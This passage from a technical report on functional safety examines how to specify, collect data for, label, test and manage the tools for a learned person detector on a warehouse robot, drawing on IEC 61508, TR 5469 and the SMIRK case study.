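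Adding a requirement to the specification of the robot's distance module means a change in one place and a few new tests, whereas adding a requirement about people on ladders means retraining and doing the full revalidation that Morikawa and Matsubara described.

### Deriving the detection range

Some requirements for the detector follow from physics. The robot travels at up to 1.6 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s², and needs 0.3 s between the moment a camera captures a person and the moment the brakes act. The person may walk towards it at 1.6 m/s the whole time. The detector therefore has to find the person at a distance of at least

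D = vt + v²/(2a) + w(t + v/a),

where v is the robot's speed, t the reaction time, a the deceleration and w the person's speed. The robot rolls 0.48 m before the brakes act and another 1.28 m while braking. During those 1.9 seconds the person covers 3.04 m, so the required range is 4.8 m.

A reviewer can check every number in this calculation against a documented source, such as the speed limit in the drive controller or a brake test record. The reviewer can also use the formula to work out the effect of a design change.

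| Change | Required range |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8 m |
| Reaction time rises to 0.4 s | 5.1 m |
| Top speed rises to 2 m/s | 6.3 m |
| Top speed falls to 0.8 m/s | 2.3 m |

The robot and the person approach each other at 3.2 m/s, so at ten frames a second each missed frame also brings them 0.32 m closer. If the person first becomes clearly visible at 6.4 m, the network has five frames to detect them before the distance falls to 4.8 m.

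The team can derive what the detector must output in a similar way. *Safe AI* (2022) proposes working backwards from the safe states of the whole system, using the condition

(∀x ∈ S) perception(x) ∈ wp(controller)(S).

S is the set of safe states, and wp(controller)(S) is the set of all inputs with which the controller keeps the system in S. The robot's controller is the module that compares distances, so whenever a person is at the 4.8 m limit, the detector must produce an output that makes this module send a stop signal. The detector can be inaccurate in many ways without being unsafe. For example, it can draw a box around only half of the person, provided the estimated distance is not too long.

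*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a related idea, the *perception contract*, which assigns to each true state of a vehicle the set of outputs its perception may produce. With such a contract, designers can prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane as long as the outputs stay within the permitted sets. The proof does not show that a real network keeps to the contract; designers check that only against recorded inputs and outputs.

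These derivations show that a team can write a useful partial specification for detecting people, because range, response time and permitted outputs are all useful and testable. The missing-specification objection is wrong on that point, but it is right that nobody can write a complete specification. The formula includes a person's walking speed of 1.6 m/s, but nothing about what that person looks like when kneeling behind a pallet in a dark jacket. Salay and colleagues conclude that a standard should relax the demand for completeness for functions like this one and require partial specifications where possible. The team then has to decide how to cover appearance, and the literature describes four main ways to do so.

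### Borrowing from sensor standards

Makers of light curtains and laser scanners have written measurable detection requirements for decades. Their product standard, IEC 61496, covers electro-sensitive protective equipment. It defines a laser scanner's detection capability using a test piece that represents a person, such as a dark cylinder of a set diameter, which the scanner has to detect anywhere in its protective zone.

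IEC TS 62998-1 extends this approach to newer kinds of sensor. According to iTeh's *WG 14*, it applies if sensors protect people, functional safety standards treat those sensors as part of the control system, and product standards such as IEC 61496 are missing or lack necessary provisions. The robot's cameras appear to meet all three conditions. The specification's scope includes detecting a body, parts of a body and associated objects, and telling them apart from other objects (IEC, 2019).

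The contents list of the same document, from IEC, could serve as headings for the detector's specification: limits of use, detection capability, sensing zones, dependability under environmental conditions, performance class and response time. The scope also helps with cases a team might forget. According to a note in it, which GlobalSpec reproduces, sensors in public places may have to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands as well as the people using them. In a warehouse, the equivalents would be hand trucks and ladders. iTeh's *Varnost strojev* (2026) lists a draft of a new European version, so the team should check which text its assessor will use.

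A test piece is useful only if a sensor that detects it will also detect the people it represents. A scanner that detects a thin, dark cylinder will almost certainly detect a leg, which is thicker and brighter. The same reasoning doesn't work for a neural network, which may detect a mannequin in dark overalls but miss a real worker in the same overalls who bends down. A good person detector should also ignore the cylinder. In Part 3 of the specification, IEC (2023) gives guidance on representative physical properties of the objects to be detected, including their materials, so that different tests produce comparable results. This makes a test repeatable, but the result for one mannequin still doesn't extend to real people.

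### Using people as the yardstick

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) requires that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the network's either. This avoids having to define the object.

To make this testable, the researchers measured how much change people tolerate. They scored visible change on a scale from 0 to 1, using established measures of image quality. About 2,000 participants judged whether images shown for 200 milliseconds each contained a car. Some of the images had been altered in one of eight ways, such as by adding blur or frost or changing the brightness. The researchers set the limit for each change at the point where people's performance dropped significantly. For frost on ordinary photographs this was 0.84, so the requirement is that a network's accuracy must not fall when frost changes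 an image by up to 0.84.

None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, although several came close. The method therefore produces a limit with a documented origin and a test that a component can fail, both of which a functional safety engineer wants from a requirement.

Its main weakness is that it limits how much performance can deteriorate, but not how many errors the network makes overall. In an illustration by Hu and colleagues, a network meets the accuracy requirement even though it classifies only one image in three correctly, both before and after a change in brightness. The robot's team would therefore need a separate requirement for performance on unaltered images. The limits also depend on the kind of image (the limit for frost was 0.61 for a set of much smaller pictures), so the team would have to repeat the experiment with images from its own cameras.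 This would be fairly quick, since 5,000 answers for one kind of change take about 17 minutes of viewing time in total.

A more serious problem for the robot is that all eight changes affect the whole image, so none of them simulates a person crouching or standing behind a shelf. The experiments covered only recognising cars, and the researchers left object detection to future work. Human sight is also a poor standard for an unlit aisle, where a laser scanner would detect a worker whom nobody could see.

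### Making the data specification the requirement

A team that cannot specify the behaviour can at least specify the examples. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) calls this common practice, and the National Academies recommend specifying learned components by the amount of training data and the dimensions along which the data must vary. For the robot, these dimensions include posture, clothing and lighting.

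ISO/IEC connect the data to the hazard analysis through four criteria. If that analysis includes a worker who kneels at a low shelf, the team would ask:

- Do the data sets contain kneeling workers at all?
- Do the test data cover all reasonable variations of the situation, such as kneeling with the back to the camera?
- Are the test data numerous and diverse enough?
- Do the results stay the same under variations that a person would consider irrelevant?

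Borg and colleagues wrote twenty data requirements for SMIRK. The images must show pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres, from every angle at which the camera can capture an upright person, and at speeds from standing still to running at 15 km/h. Other requirements cover the accuracy of the labels. A reviewer can check most of the twenty by counting or measuring, which restores some of the traceability that conventional software has.

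These requirements cover the training data, but the safety function depends on how the trained model behaves. ISO/IEC warn that even a well-designed data set does not guarantee that training will encode the intended behaviour for each risk. Two networks trained on the same data can also pass the same tests but behave differently. A data specification is necessary, but it therefore cannot replace a requirement for the model's performance.

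The National Academies suggest training on small samples first and plotting accuracy against the amount of data, so that designers can estimate how many images they need for a given accuracy. They add that the accuracy target is a trade-off between the cost of data, the error rate and the cost of dealing with errors elsewhere in the design. In a safety function, however, the target should come from the hazard. If the curve shows that the team can't afford enough images to reach it, the team should change the architecture instead of lowering the target.

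### Narrowing the task: the requirements of SMIRK

The last approach is to restrict the task until the specification covers it. SMIRK restricts its task heavily. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian appears, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. The system's only safety requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A radar detects objects, and the network has to recognise any pedestrian among them when a collision is less than four seconds away. The more detailed performance requirements have numerical thresholds.

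| Subject | Requirement | Origin of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 93% of pedestrians within 80 m | A worked example in AMLAS, then confirmed by experiment |
| Misses | No more than 7% within 50 m | Inspired by an earlier study |
| False detections | No more than 0.1% per image within 80 m | Inspired by the same study |
| Sequences | In 99% of sequences of five images, no more than one miss | Adapted from an earlier pedestrian detector |
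| Position | Within 50 cm of the true position | Adapted from the same detector |
| Speed | At least ten images per second | Faster processing would hardly shorten the braking distance |

Four robustness requirements extend these targets to all situations in the defined operating conditions and to upright pedestrians of any pose, size and appearance. The specification excludes people who sit or lie on the road. The robot's builder could not copy that exclusion, because the protective stop must also protect a worker who has fallen in the aisle.

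The numbers do not transfer to the robot either, because Borg and colleagues assume that a driver can brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian, and the robot has no driver. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson point out in *Implementing requirements using ML* that the same model can be fit for purpose in one system and unfit in another. The SMIRK team related the processing speed and the four-second limit to braking distance, and checked the limit against the car's braking distances at different speeds. But no calculation connects 93% or 7% to a tolerable rate of accidents.

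### What the SMIRK tests reveal about its requirements

An independent group tested the network on images the developers had not used. The network alone produced too many false detections, so SMIRK also has a filter that rejects images too different from the training data.

| Measure | Limit in the test | Network alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
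| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets all its requirements, but it fails one of them as written. The requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, whereas the test used a limit of 3%, and the system's result was 2.3%. Traceability is meant to catch such mismatches, and a reviewer could find this one without any knowledge of neural networks.

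The filter's results also show how an average can hide a high miss rate for one group. The filter made false detections much rarer but added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres. The test images show three figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The construction worker accounts for 2,546 of the added misses. Since the three figures appear about equally often, the system must have missed him in 8% to 9% of the images that show him within 50 metres, which is above the 7% limit. This is probably because none of the figures in the training images wore work clothes. A warehouse robot with the same weakness would be more likely to miss the workers around it, so its requirement should apply to each group separately.

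The system also performs poorly on partly hidden pedestrians. With its filter, it missed the pedestrian in 22% of the 1,031 images in which one was entering or leaving the picture. The safety case records this as a known weakness, but no performance requirement limits the miss rate for such images.

The sequence results also show that requirements for single images are not enough. If misses were independent, the network alone would have missed twice or more in about 0.002% of sequences. The measured figure is roughly seventy times higher, because consecutive images show the same person in the same clothes and posture. The robot's team therefore has to set the requirement for a whole approach, from the first clear view to the last moment at which the robot can still stop. Raising the miss rate per image to the fifth power would underestimate the risk of missing someone in five consecutive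 frames.

In the simulated drives, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, each time at the first possible image. It still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios, where the pedestrian had started only 15 and 20 metres in front of a fast-moving car. No recognition requirement could have prevented these collisions. The robot would have the same problem if a worker stepped out from behind a rack 2.5 metres ahead. The robot could stop in time at 0.8 m/s but not at 1.6 m/s, so the requirement for blind corners belongs to the speed limitation function, which is conventional software.

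Restricting SMIRK's task made it possible to write and test a full set of requirements, but even this minimal system needed 34 separate documents and other items of evidence. A warehouse is easier to restrict than a public road, and the National Academies describe the environment of warehouse robots as reasonably predictable. The builder could limit operation to lit aisles and require staff to wear high-visibility vests, but someone or something would have to enforce each restriction. A visitor without a vest could still walk in front of the robot, even though the specification would not cover that case. A second network that checked for vests would make its own errors.

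### How far conventional perception software escapes

A programmer could also write a person detector by hand, with rules about outlines, proportions and movement. Each rule would have a written statement, and a reviewer could trace the code to that statement. If the rule for crouching people were wrong, the programmer could usually fix it without affecting the rule for standing people. Conventional software thus largely avoids two of the difficulties: the loss of individual statements and interference between countermeasures.

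Writing the rules by hand does not avoid the third problem. The programmer could not derive the rules from the word "person" and would choose proportions that worked on sample pictures. The rules could then fail to detect a worker carrying a large box, even if the code implemented them perfectly. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, call the difference between the intended and the specified function the *semantic gap*. They say it arises because developers do not directly specify a network's parameters and because the environment is too complex to specify adequately. Only the first cause is specific to learned components.

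The car industry has already accepted that perception needs separate treatment. Its standard on the safety of the intended functionality, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a system perceives its surroundings inadequately. The standard applies to both learned and conventional software.

Incomplete specifications are also common outside perception. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022) cites an infusion pump whose incomplete specification led to a false alarm during verification, which the engineers could remove only by writing a much more complex specification. It also describes a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. A robot that never moved would satisfy that requirement. Similarly, a protective stop that was always active would satisfy "detect every person". The team therefore needs to specify a limit on false stops as well as on missed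 detections.

The objection does not apply to a laser scanner, which performs a different task. The scanner must detect any object above a certain size in a given plane, so nobody has to define a person.

The objection is therefore a stronger argument against automatic recognition of people than against machine learning. The learned detector still has two specific disadvantages. It contains no statements, and everything must be retested after a change.

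### A trace from hazard to test

The team can still build a documented chain from the hazard to a test result, as long as it marks how each link follows from the one before. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* mentions partial models, which record how complete each of their parts is. The table below does something similar for one hazard.

| Item | Content | How it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard H-1 | The moving platform hits or pins a person in an aisle | Hazard analysis |
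| Safety requirement SR-1 | The platform comes to a standstill before it touches anyone who approaches at up to 1.6 m/s (PL d) | Risk assessment |
| Safety requirement SR-1.1 | The protective stop responds to a person at 4.8 m or more, within 0.3 s | Calculation |
| Model requirement MR-1 | In each listed condition, the network detects the person at least once between 6.4 m and 4.8 m, in at least a share p of approaches | Distances by calculation; **conditions and p by judgement** |
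| Data requirement DR-1 | Each listed condition appears in at least n approaches, by at least k different people, at distances that include 4.8 to 6.4 m | Conditions from MR-1; n and k from statistics and judgement |
| Test T-1 | For people who appear in no training image, the share of late or missing detections is at most 1 − p in each condition | Measurement |

Deriving MR-1 from SR-1.1 requires judgement. SR-1.1 applies to anyone, whereas MR-1 covers a list of postures, clothes, loads, obstructions and lighting conditions, and no calculation can show that the list is complete. There is little published guidance on this step. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) found that a survey of safety requirements for learned components did not address how to derive them from the system's safety objectives.

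The value of p is no easier to justify. If one person approaches per hour and the network is allotted half of the PL d budget, as in the earlier calculation, it may miss at most one approach in two million. No realistic number of recorded approaches could demonstrate that rate. Braband and Schäbe add that a team has to weight classification errors by importance rather than just count them, so p may have to differ between conditions. The team can set a lower p only if another safety measure, such as an independent sensor, covers the remaining risk.

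The trace also has a gap between DR-1 and T-1, where training takes place. The documents cover the steps up to the images, and then the test results, but none explains the trained weights. When the robot misses someone in service, the team can still use the trace to narrow down the cause. If the person's posture and clothing are on the list, the problem lies in the data, the training or the test. If they are not, the specification was incomplete, and the team has to extend the list before collecting more images.

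Judgement can still leave evidence that an assessor can check. Schnitzer and colleagues turn matters of opinion into yes-or-no requirements, such as requiring a set number of independent experts to have reviewed and approved a decision. They also warn that fixed thresholds for a component can create false confidence about the whole system. SMIRK's requirements for size and appearance came from a formal inspection, in which reviewers read the draft separately before meeting.

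The National Academies suggest having several teams write the requirements independently and treating good agreement as a sign that the requirements are valid. The robot's builder could ask its engineers and a group of warehouse workers to list the conditions separately. Suppose the engineers list 40, the workers list 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The builder could then estimate the total with the capture-recapture method, which biologists use to count animals and the SMIRK team used to estimate the work remaining after its inspections. The estimate is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50 conditions. The two lists together contain 46, so about four would still be missing. The true number is probably higher, because the method assumes the groups work independently, and people who know the same warehouse tend to overlook the same things.

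## Controlling data collection and labelling

Data requirement DR-1 calls for at least n recorded approaches in every listed condition, by at least k different people. The network's behaviour still needs its own requirement, but the images and labels are the last things a reviewer can check one by one, because training produces only weights. The robot's builder therefore has good reason to treat the data set as a conventional team treats a module design, with a specification, a reviewer, a version number and links to the hazards.

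### The data set as a design document

Nothing in IEC 61508 prevents its requirements from being applied to data collection and labelling. *Functional Safety of Data Configured Devices*, by the chip maker Analog Devices, points out that the standard's definition of software explicitly includes data. ISO/IEC's comments on the technique "data recording and analysis" apply it to specifying and managing training, validation and test sets. The car industry has gone further. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) report in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that ISO/PAS 8800 emphasises a two-way link between each AI safety requirement and its data set requirements. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the overall change as a shift in safety focus from implementation to data and tooling.

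Configuration management is the easiest part to transfer. The 61508 Association (2023), in its template for assessors, expects a developer to fix baselines (stable versions used as the basis for further work), rebuild earlier ones, prevent unauthorised changes and link every change to a request. It also expects the developer to keep master copies of the software and data for the release's operational lifetime. For the robot, a version of the data set could be a list of checksums, one for each image and label file. Correcting a single box then creates a new version, and anyone can prove which version produced the weights.

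The builder may not be able to keep the images for the robot's whole lifetime, because they show identifiable workers who may be entitled to have them deleted under European data protection law. If images were deleted, the builder could no longer rebuild the baseline, so it should settle the legal basis for keeping them before the first recording.

The car industry repeatedly relabels data and retrains models, a cycle that *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) calls the "data flywheel". This also makes control harder, because each cycle changes the design document and requires another review. The same paper notes that there is little literature on turning the safety properties of a data set into measurable constraints and traceable requirements.

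The template's checks for application data are a guide to what a reviewer should look for: completeness, correct values, and consistency with the data structures. A script can confirm that every image has a recording number, a date, an aisle and a code for each person, that every tag has a permitted value, and that each condition reaches n and k. It cannot detect whether a worker tagged as kneeling is actually crouching, so the reviewer has to look at a random sample of images.

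The specification should also be written before the data are chosen. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, warns against writing the specification from whatever data are available. A builder who already owns 50,000 images from daytime shifts, for example, will be tempted to specify only daytime operation and then judge the data set complete.

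### The four criteria for test data

TR 5469 suggests evidence for each of ISO/IEC's four criteria.

| Criterion | Evidence that ISO/IEC suggest | What the robot's reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| a) Every safety-relevant scenario has data | A set of data attributes for each identified risk | A list that links hazard H-1 to postures, clothing, loads and lighting |
| b) The test data cover all reasonable variations | A search for each set of attributes, and a check of the other attributes for unintended bias | Coverage counts, and a breakdown of the kneeling workers by aisle and date |
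| c) The test data are numerous and diverse enough | An amount derived from the intended risk reduction, and a review of the collection process | Approaches and people in each condition, compared with n and k |
| d) Results are stable under irrelevant variations | Independent training and test data, robustness tests, and a review of the data sources | Whether any person or recording appears in both sets |

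The reviewer can approve the evidence for a) and b) before training begins. The evidence for d) requires the trained network, except for the data separation and the tampering check. Criterion c) is the weakest as written, because it calls for "complete coverage of the possible states of the system after training", which no finite test set can provide. The builder should replace that phrase with values of n and k that it has chosen and can justify.

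For criterion b), ISO/IEC also mention removing real images to rebalance a data set. A reviewer should ask to see the removed images, since they may include the rare and difficult ones.

An annex of TR 5469 grades the measures for low-, middle- and high-level requirements. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Subject | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to hazards | Record the main causes of reduced safety and reflect them in the data attributes | Analyse the risks of the whole system, and the features of the environment that make learning difficult | Study earlier results from the field, and apply methods such as fault tree analysis |
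| Coverage | Some data for each major risk factor, and for combinations that are risky together | Every pair of values for particularly relevant risk factors, in principle | A standard set for each risk, such as every pair or every triple |
| Diversity | Unbiased samples, with a record of the steps taken against bias | Estimated frequency of each case, compared with the data | Indicators of how well the data cover the inside of each case |

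ISO/IEC do not assign these levels to SILs. The middle column looks reasonable for a robot at about SIL 2, but the assessor has to agree. At the low level, a team that cannot collect enough training data for a case may loosen the coverage standard, provided that it records what it will check individually in system integration tests against the original standard. The reviewer should watch how often the team does this. Such a record is acceptable for one awkward case, but if the team has written one for every night-time condition, the data collection has failed.

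### What pairwise coverage checks

Suppose the builder describes each recording of a worker by six attributes.

| Attribute | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Posture | Standing, bending, crouching, kneeling, lying | 5 |
| Clothing | Dark overalls, high-visibility vest, light clothes, cold-store suit | 4 |
| Load | None, box, hand truck, ladder | 4 |
| Hidden part | None, legs, upper body, one side | 4 |
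| Lighting | Daylight, lamps, failing lamps | 3 |
| View of the person | Front, back, left, right, oblique | 5 |

This gives 5 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 4,800 combinations. If ten people each act out every combination separately and each recording takes two minutes, recording takes 1,600 hours.

*Pairwise coverage* requires only that every pair of values from two different attributes occurs together at least once. There are 259 such pairs, and one recording covers 15 of them. Posture and view form 25 pairs, and each recording can contain only one of those, so the builder needs at least 25 cases. If every combination is physically possible, an orthogonal array, a standard statistical design, covers all 259 pairs in exactly 25 cases. With ten people per case, the recordings take a little over eight hours.

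Some combinations are impossible, such as a person pushing a hand truck while lying on the floor. The builder should list each excluded combination with a reason, so that the reviewer can object if one was left out only because it was inconvenient.

Pairwise coverage does not ensure that the data include every combination of three or more attribute values. The data may include kneeling workers in dark overalls, kneeling workers under failing lamps, and dark overalls under failing lamps, but never a kneeling worker in dark overalls under failing lamps, who is probably the hardest to see. The six attributes form 1,423 triples, and 25 cases contain at most 500 of them, so at least 923 never occur. Covering every triple takes at least 100 cases, and the builder could record 100 in about 33 hours. For a function that has to find people in poor light, covering the triples of posture, clothing and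 lighting seems worth the extra days.

The count also covers only attributes. If the team filmed all the kneeling workers in one aisle on one morning, the coverage report would look perfect, but the network might learn to associate kneeling people with that aisle's blue racking. ISO/IEC's middle-level measure for diversity addresses this by having the team check each case for significant bias in the distribution of attributes outside the case. The reviewer can ask for that breakdown by aisle, date and camera.

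### A labelling policy for the robot

In TR 5469's road-vehicle example, the two independent annotators mark lane boundaries pixel by pixel, and the third labels a random 10% in the same way. TR 5469 also lists the treatment of partly hidden objects and the distribution of labelling quality as matters for the policy. It does not specify what happens when the two annotators disagree or what the team should do with the third set of labels, so the robot's policy has to cover both.

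| Question | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| What counts as a person? | Any visible body part above a set size, including a hand that sticks out from behind a shelf, but no posters or reflections |
| Where does the box end? | At the estimated position of the feet, even if a pallet hides them |
| What if the annotator is unsure? | Draw the box and mark it as doubtful; a senior annotator decides, and a doubtful case remains a person |
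| How do the two annotators work? | Neither can see the other's boxes or any suggestions from a network |
| What if they disagree? | Keep every person that either of them found, unless a reviewer rejects the box and records why |
| What does the third annotator do? | Label the random 10% from scratch, to estimate how many people the first two missed |
| What does the team record? | The annotator, the date, and the versions of the policy and the labelling tool |

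The rule about feet can determine whether the robot stops. Suppose the software calculates a person's distance from the point where the lower edge of the box meets the floor. The camera is 1 m above the floor, and a worker stands 4 m away, directly behind a load 0.5 m high. If annotators draw boxes only around what they can see, the network will learn to end the box at the top of the load. The line of sight through that edge drops 0.5 m over 4 m and reaches the floor at 8 m. The software would calculate twice the real distance, which is beyond the 4.8 m limit, and the robot would not stop. However, the rule requires annotators to guess where hidden feet are, so their boxes will differ more. The policy should state how large a difference is acceptable.

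Many teams now let software propose the labels. Abbaspour and colleagues describe commercial platforms that use large pre-trained models to outline objects, which reduces manual work and makes the labels more consistent. They still consider expert checks critical in difficult scenes, such as those with several hidden people or bad weather. The tool's errors can also be consistent, such as missing people behind wire mesh in every image. If both annotators start from its suggestions, they are no longer independent.

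### How many people the labels miss

Having two annotators label each image can greatly reduce the number of missed people if the annotators' misses are independent. If each annotator misses 0.5% of 100,000 people, one annotator alone leaves about 500 people unlabelled. With independent misses, the probability that both miss the same person is 0.005² = 0.000025, which leaves two or three people unlabelled.

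That calculation assumes that all people are equally easy to find. In a warehouse they are not. Let p be the probability that an annotator misses a particular person. Averaged over all the people, the probability that both annotators miss the same one is

E[p²] = (E[p])² + Var(p).

The first term on the right is the optimistic figure. The second grows with how much people differ in how hard they are to spot. Suppose 400 of the 100,000 people are so well hidden that every annotator misses them, and each annotator also misses 0.1% of the rest at random. Each annotator misses about 500 people in total, as before, but together they miss about 400 instead of two or three.

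The agreement between the annotators does not reveal this. Each finds about 99,500 people and they have about 99,400 in common, so a capture-recapture estimate gives a total of 99,600. The annotators found that many between them, so the estimate suggests that nobody is missing.

The third annotator helps only if they see something the others do not. If the first two annotators' misses were independent, the random 10% would contain on average 0.25 people whom both had missed, so the third would usually find none. If the third found 20, that would suggest at least 200 in the whole set and disprove independence. Finding none proves little, because the third annotator follows the same policy and looks at the same dark pixels. The builder needs another source of information, such as neighbouring video frames, a thermal camera recording alongside, or staged recordings with a known number of people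 in the aisle.

Measured error rates suggest that even 0.5% is optimistic. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) describes the re-annotation of several public data sets used to compare detectors. The number of annotated objects rose by 60% in KITTI, which contains street scenes, and by 40% in COCO, which contains everyday photographs, largely because the original annotators had missed objects. KITTI's original labels therefore covered at most 63% of the objects in the new version.

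*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) identified 384 pedestrian label errors, under one definition, in 1,497 KITTI images with 896 original pedestrian labels. The errors amounted to between 4% and 76% of the original labels, depending on how certain the new annotators had to be and how tall the figure was in the image. Cheaper ways of relabelling could also introduce new errors.

These data sets were not made for safety functions, and some of the missed people appear small in the images. A fully visible adult 4.8 m from the robot would be much harder to overlook. Even so, the range from 4% to 76% is a reason for caution when writing "label errors below 1%" into a specification. That limit is meaningless until the labelling policy defines which people must be labelled, and a team could meet it by excluding everyone who is hard to see.

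Unlike missing labels in the training set, missing labels in the test set distort the evaluation of the network. If the network fails to detect an unlabelled person, the test does not count a miss, so the measured miss rate is too low. If the network detects that person, the test counts a false detection, and the team may raise the score threshold to remove correct detections that the test counted as false. The test set therefore needs the most careful labelling, although it is usually smaller than the training set.

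### Are the weights configuration data?

Some developers hope to avoid much of this work by certifying the network code and treating the weights as its settings. They argue that the code is a fixed program and the weights are only a file of numbers it loads. Informative Annex G of IEC 61508-3 already gives guidance on adapting the lifecycle for "data driven systems".

The guidance was written for conventional systems whose underlying function already meets IEC 61508. Besides railway track layouts, Analog Devices cites a laser scanner whose zones an engineer sets for a particular robot cell, and an air traffic system with a database of obstacles. The typical faults are wrong units, incompatible settings, corruption during download and missing entries.

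Annex G sorts such systems into six groups by how far the application can be configured and how powerful the means of configuration are. The group with the fewest requirements covers devices with only a few parameters, where the data can select built-in behaviour but cannot define a new algorithm. The next group allows more extensive settings and adds consistency checks. In the group with the most requirements, users configure the system in an ordinary programming language, and most of the normal lifecycle still applies.

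| Check from the first two groups | Zones of a laser scanner | Weights of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the data items | Each distance, with its permitted range | Only the number and format of the weights |
| Confirm that the device holds the right data | Compare a checksum | Compare a checksum |
| Prevent changes after configuration | Lock the settings | Lock the file |
| Validate all combinations of the data | Feasible with few parameters | Impossible, except for the one set delivered |
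| Check consistency and rules | The warning zone must be larger than the stop zone | No known rule relates one weight to another |
| Compare the data with reality | Measure the zones on the floor | Nothing in the warehouse corresponds to a single weight |

The robot ships with only one set of weights, so a defender of the analogy could answer the fourth row by saying that there is only one combination to validate. But validating it means showing that the network detects people, which is the task the builder hoped to avoid. Engineers also can't check the weights one by one, the way they can see that a stop distance of 2 m in the scanner's settings should be 4.8 m, because nobody knows what value each weight should have.

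The analogy between a network's weights and a scanner's settings also fails because the weights define the behaviour instead of selecting it. A scanner without its settings still measures distances, whereas a network with random weights detects nothing. The weights are therefore closer to a program than to a setting, and the reduced requirements for simple parameters do not suit them.

Edition 3 will not change this, although it moves the guidance to its own annex. According to IEC's contents list for the 2025 draft, the new Annex J is informative and has sections on systems with few parameters, systems with extensive configurability, and tools, but none on learned parameters. Analog Devices expects clearer text without a significant change in the requirements.

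The builder should still use the parts of the guidance that fit. A checksum at start-up, a locked file and a check that the weights match the network code prevent mistakes such as a technician loading last year's version. The detector's score threshold and the robot's 4.8 m stop distance are ordinary configuration data, so the guidance applies to them as written.

### Failure analysis of the pipeline

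Checks on the finished data set cannot find every mistake, so the team should also examine the steps that produce it. *Process failure modes and effects analysis* (process FMEA) comes from manufacturing. The team takes each step in turn and asks how it could go wrong, what would cause that, how it would affect the product, and which existing check would notice. It then adds measures where the answers are unsatisfactory. ISO/IEC recommend the method for finding sources of bias and limitation in offline training, but they give no worked example. Three rows for the robot could look like this:

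| Step and failure | Cause | Effect on the robot | Existing check | New measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection: all kneeling workers are in one aisle | A single recording session | Misses kneeling workers elsewhere | Pairwise coverage, which does not include aisles | Require at least three aisles and three dates per posture |
| Labelling: annotators skip hands at the edge of a shelf | The policy gives no minimum size | Learns to ignore partly hidden people | The third annotator, who follows the same policy | Add a size rule, and staged recordings with a known number of people |
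| Division: frames of one recording are in both the training and the test set | A script that assigns single images at random | Passes the test but misses unfamiliar people | None | Assign whole recordings and people, and compare their codes automatically |

Many companies score each row from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores. For the robot, difficulty of detection is more informative than severity, because nearly every row ends with a missed person and so has a similar severity score. The labelling failure is the hardest of the three failures to detect, since the same omission affects training and testing and no later step is likely to expose it.

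The group can only analyse the problems its members think of, so it should include an annotator and someone who works in the warehouse. The annotator will know which images people rush through at the end of a shift.

### Keeping training and test data apart

Random division of images, covered in the third row of the analysis, is a common default. At ten frames a second, the approach from 6.4 m to 4.8 m yields five nearly identical images. If each image has an 80% chance of going into the training set and otherwise goes into the test set, any test image has a 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%, chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set. The test would then mainly measure how well the network has memorised its training scenes. Assigning each recording to a single set keeps these near-duplicates together, and doing the same for each person ensures that the network is tested on people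 who do not appear in the training set, as T-1 requires.

ISO/IEC mention three ways to enforce the separation: tools, independent teams or organisations, and management and assessment of the process. IET suggests linking the degree of independence to the required risk reduction, and using separate teams for development and testing. For the degrees of independence, ISO/IEC refer to the rules on independent assessment in IEC 61508-1. The 61508 Association reproduces the table, which calls for an independent person or an independent department at SIL 2, depending on the project. An independent person has no direct responsibility for the work under assessment. For a company's first neural network in a safety function, an independent department is the safer choice, and a small company may have to hire an outside firm instead.

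The independent group would keep the test images on a server that the developers cannot read, and log every use, because repeatedly using the images to choose a model would bias the test results. It should also employ its own annotators. Otherwise, the same person may overlook half-hidden workers in both the training and test images, and the test would not reveal the error.

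## Controlling training, model selection and retraining

Once the data set is under version control and an independent group holds the test images, the robot's team can start training. Nobody can review the weights one by one, but the team can control the training software, the choice of which trained network to use, and every later change to that network. IEC 61508 covers these in its requirements on support tools, configuration management and modification, which its committee wrote with compilers and source code in mind.

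### Tool classes T1, T2 and T3

An *offline support tool* is software that developers use during a project and that cannot directly influence the safety system while it runs. The 61508 Association sets out the three classes of the 2010 edition:

- A *T1* tool produces nothing that can contribute, directly or indirectly, to the executable code, including its data. A text editor is an example.
- A *T2* tool tests or verifies the design or the code. A faulty one can overlook a defect but can't create one. Static analysis tools belong here.
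- A *T3* tool produces output that can contribute, directly or indirectly, to the executable code. The usual example is an optimising compiler.

The definition of T1 counts data as part of the executable code. Weights are data that the robot's network code loads at start-up, so the software that produces them is T3. Several other tools in the pipeline are T3 for the same reason.

| Tool | Class | Reason |
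|---|---|---|
| Editor for project documents | T1 | Nothing it produces reaches the robot |
| Labelling tool | T3 | A misplaced box changes the loss, and so the weights |
| Data version control | T3 | Delivering last month's images by mistake changes the weights |
| Training framework and training script | T3 | They compute the weights |
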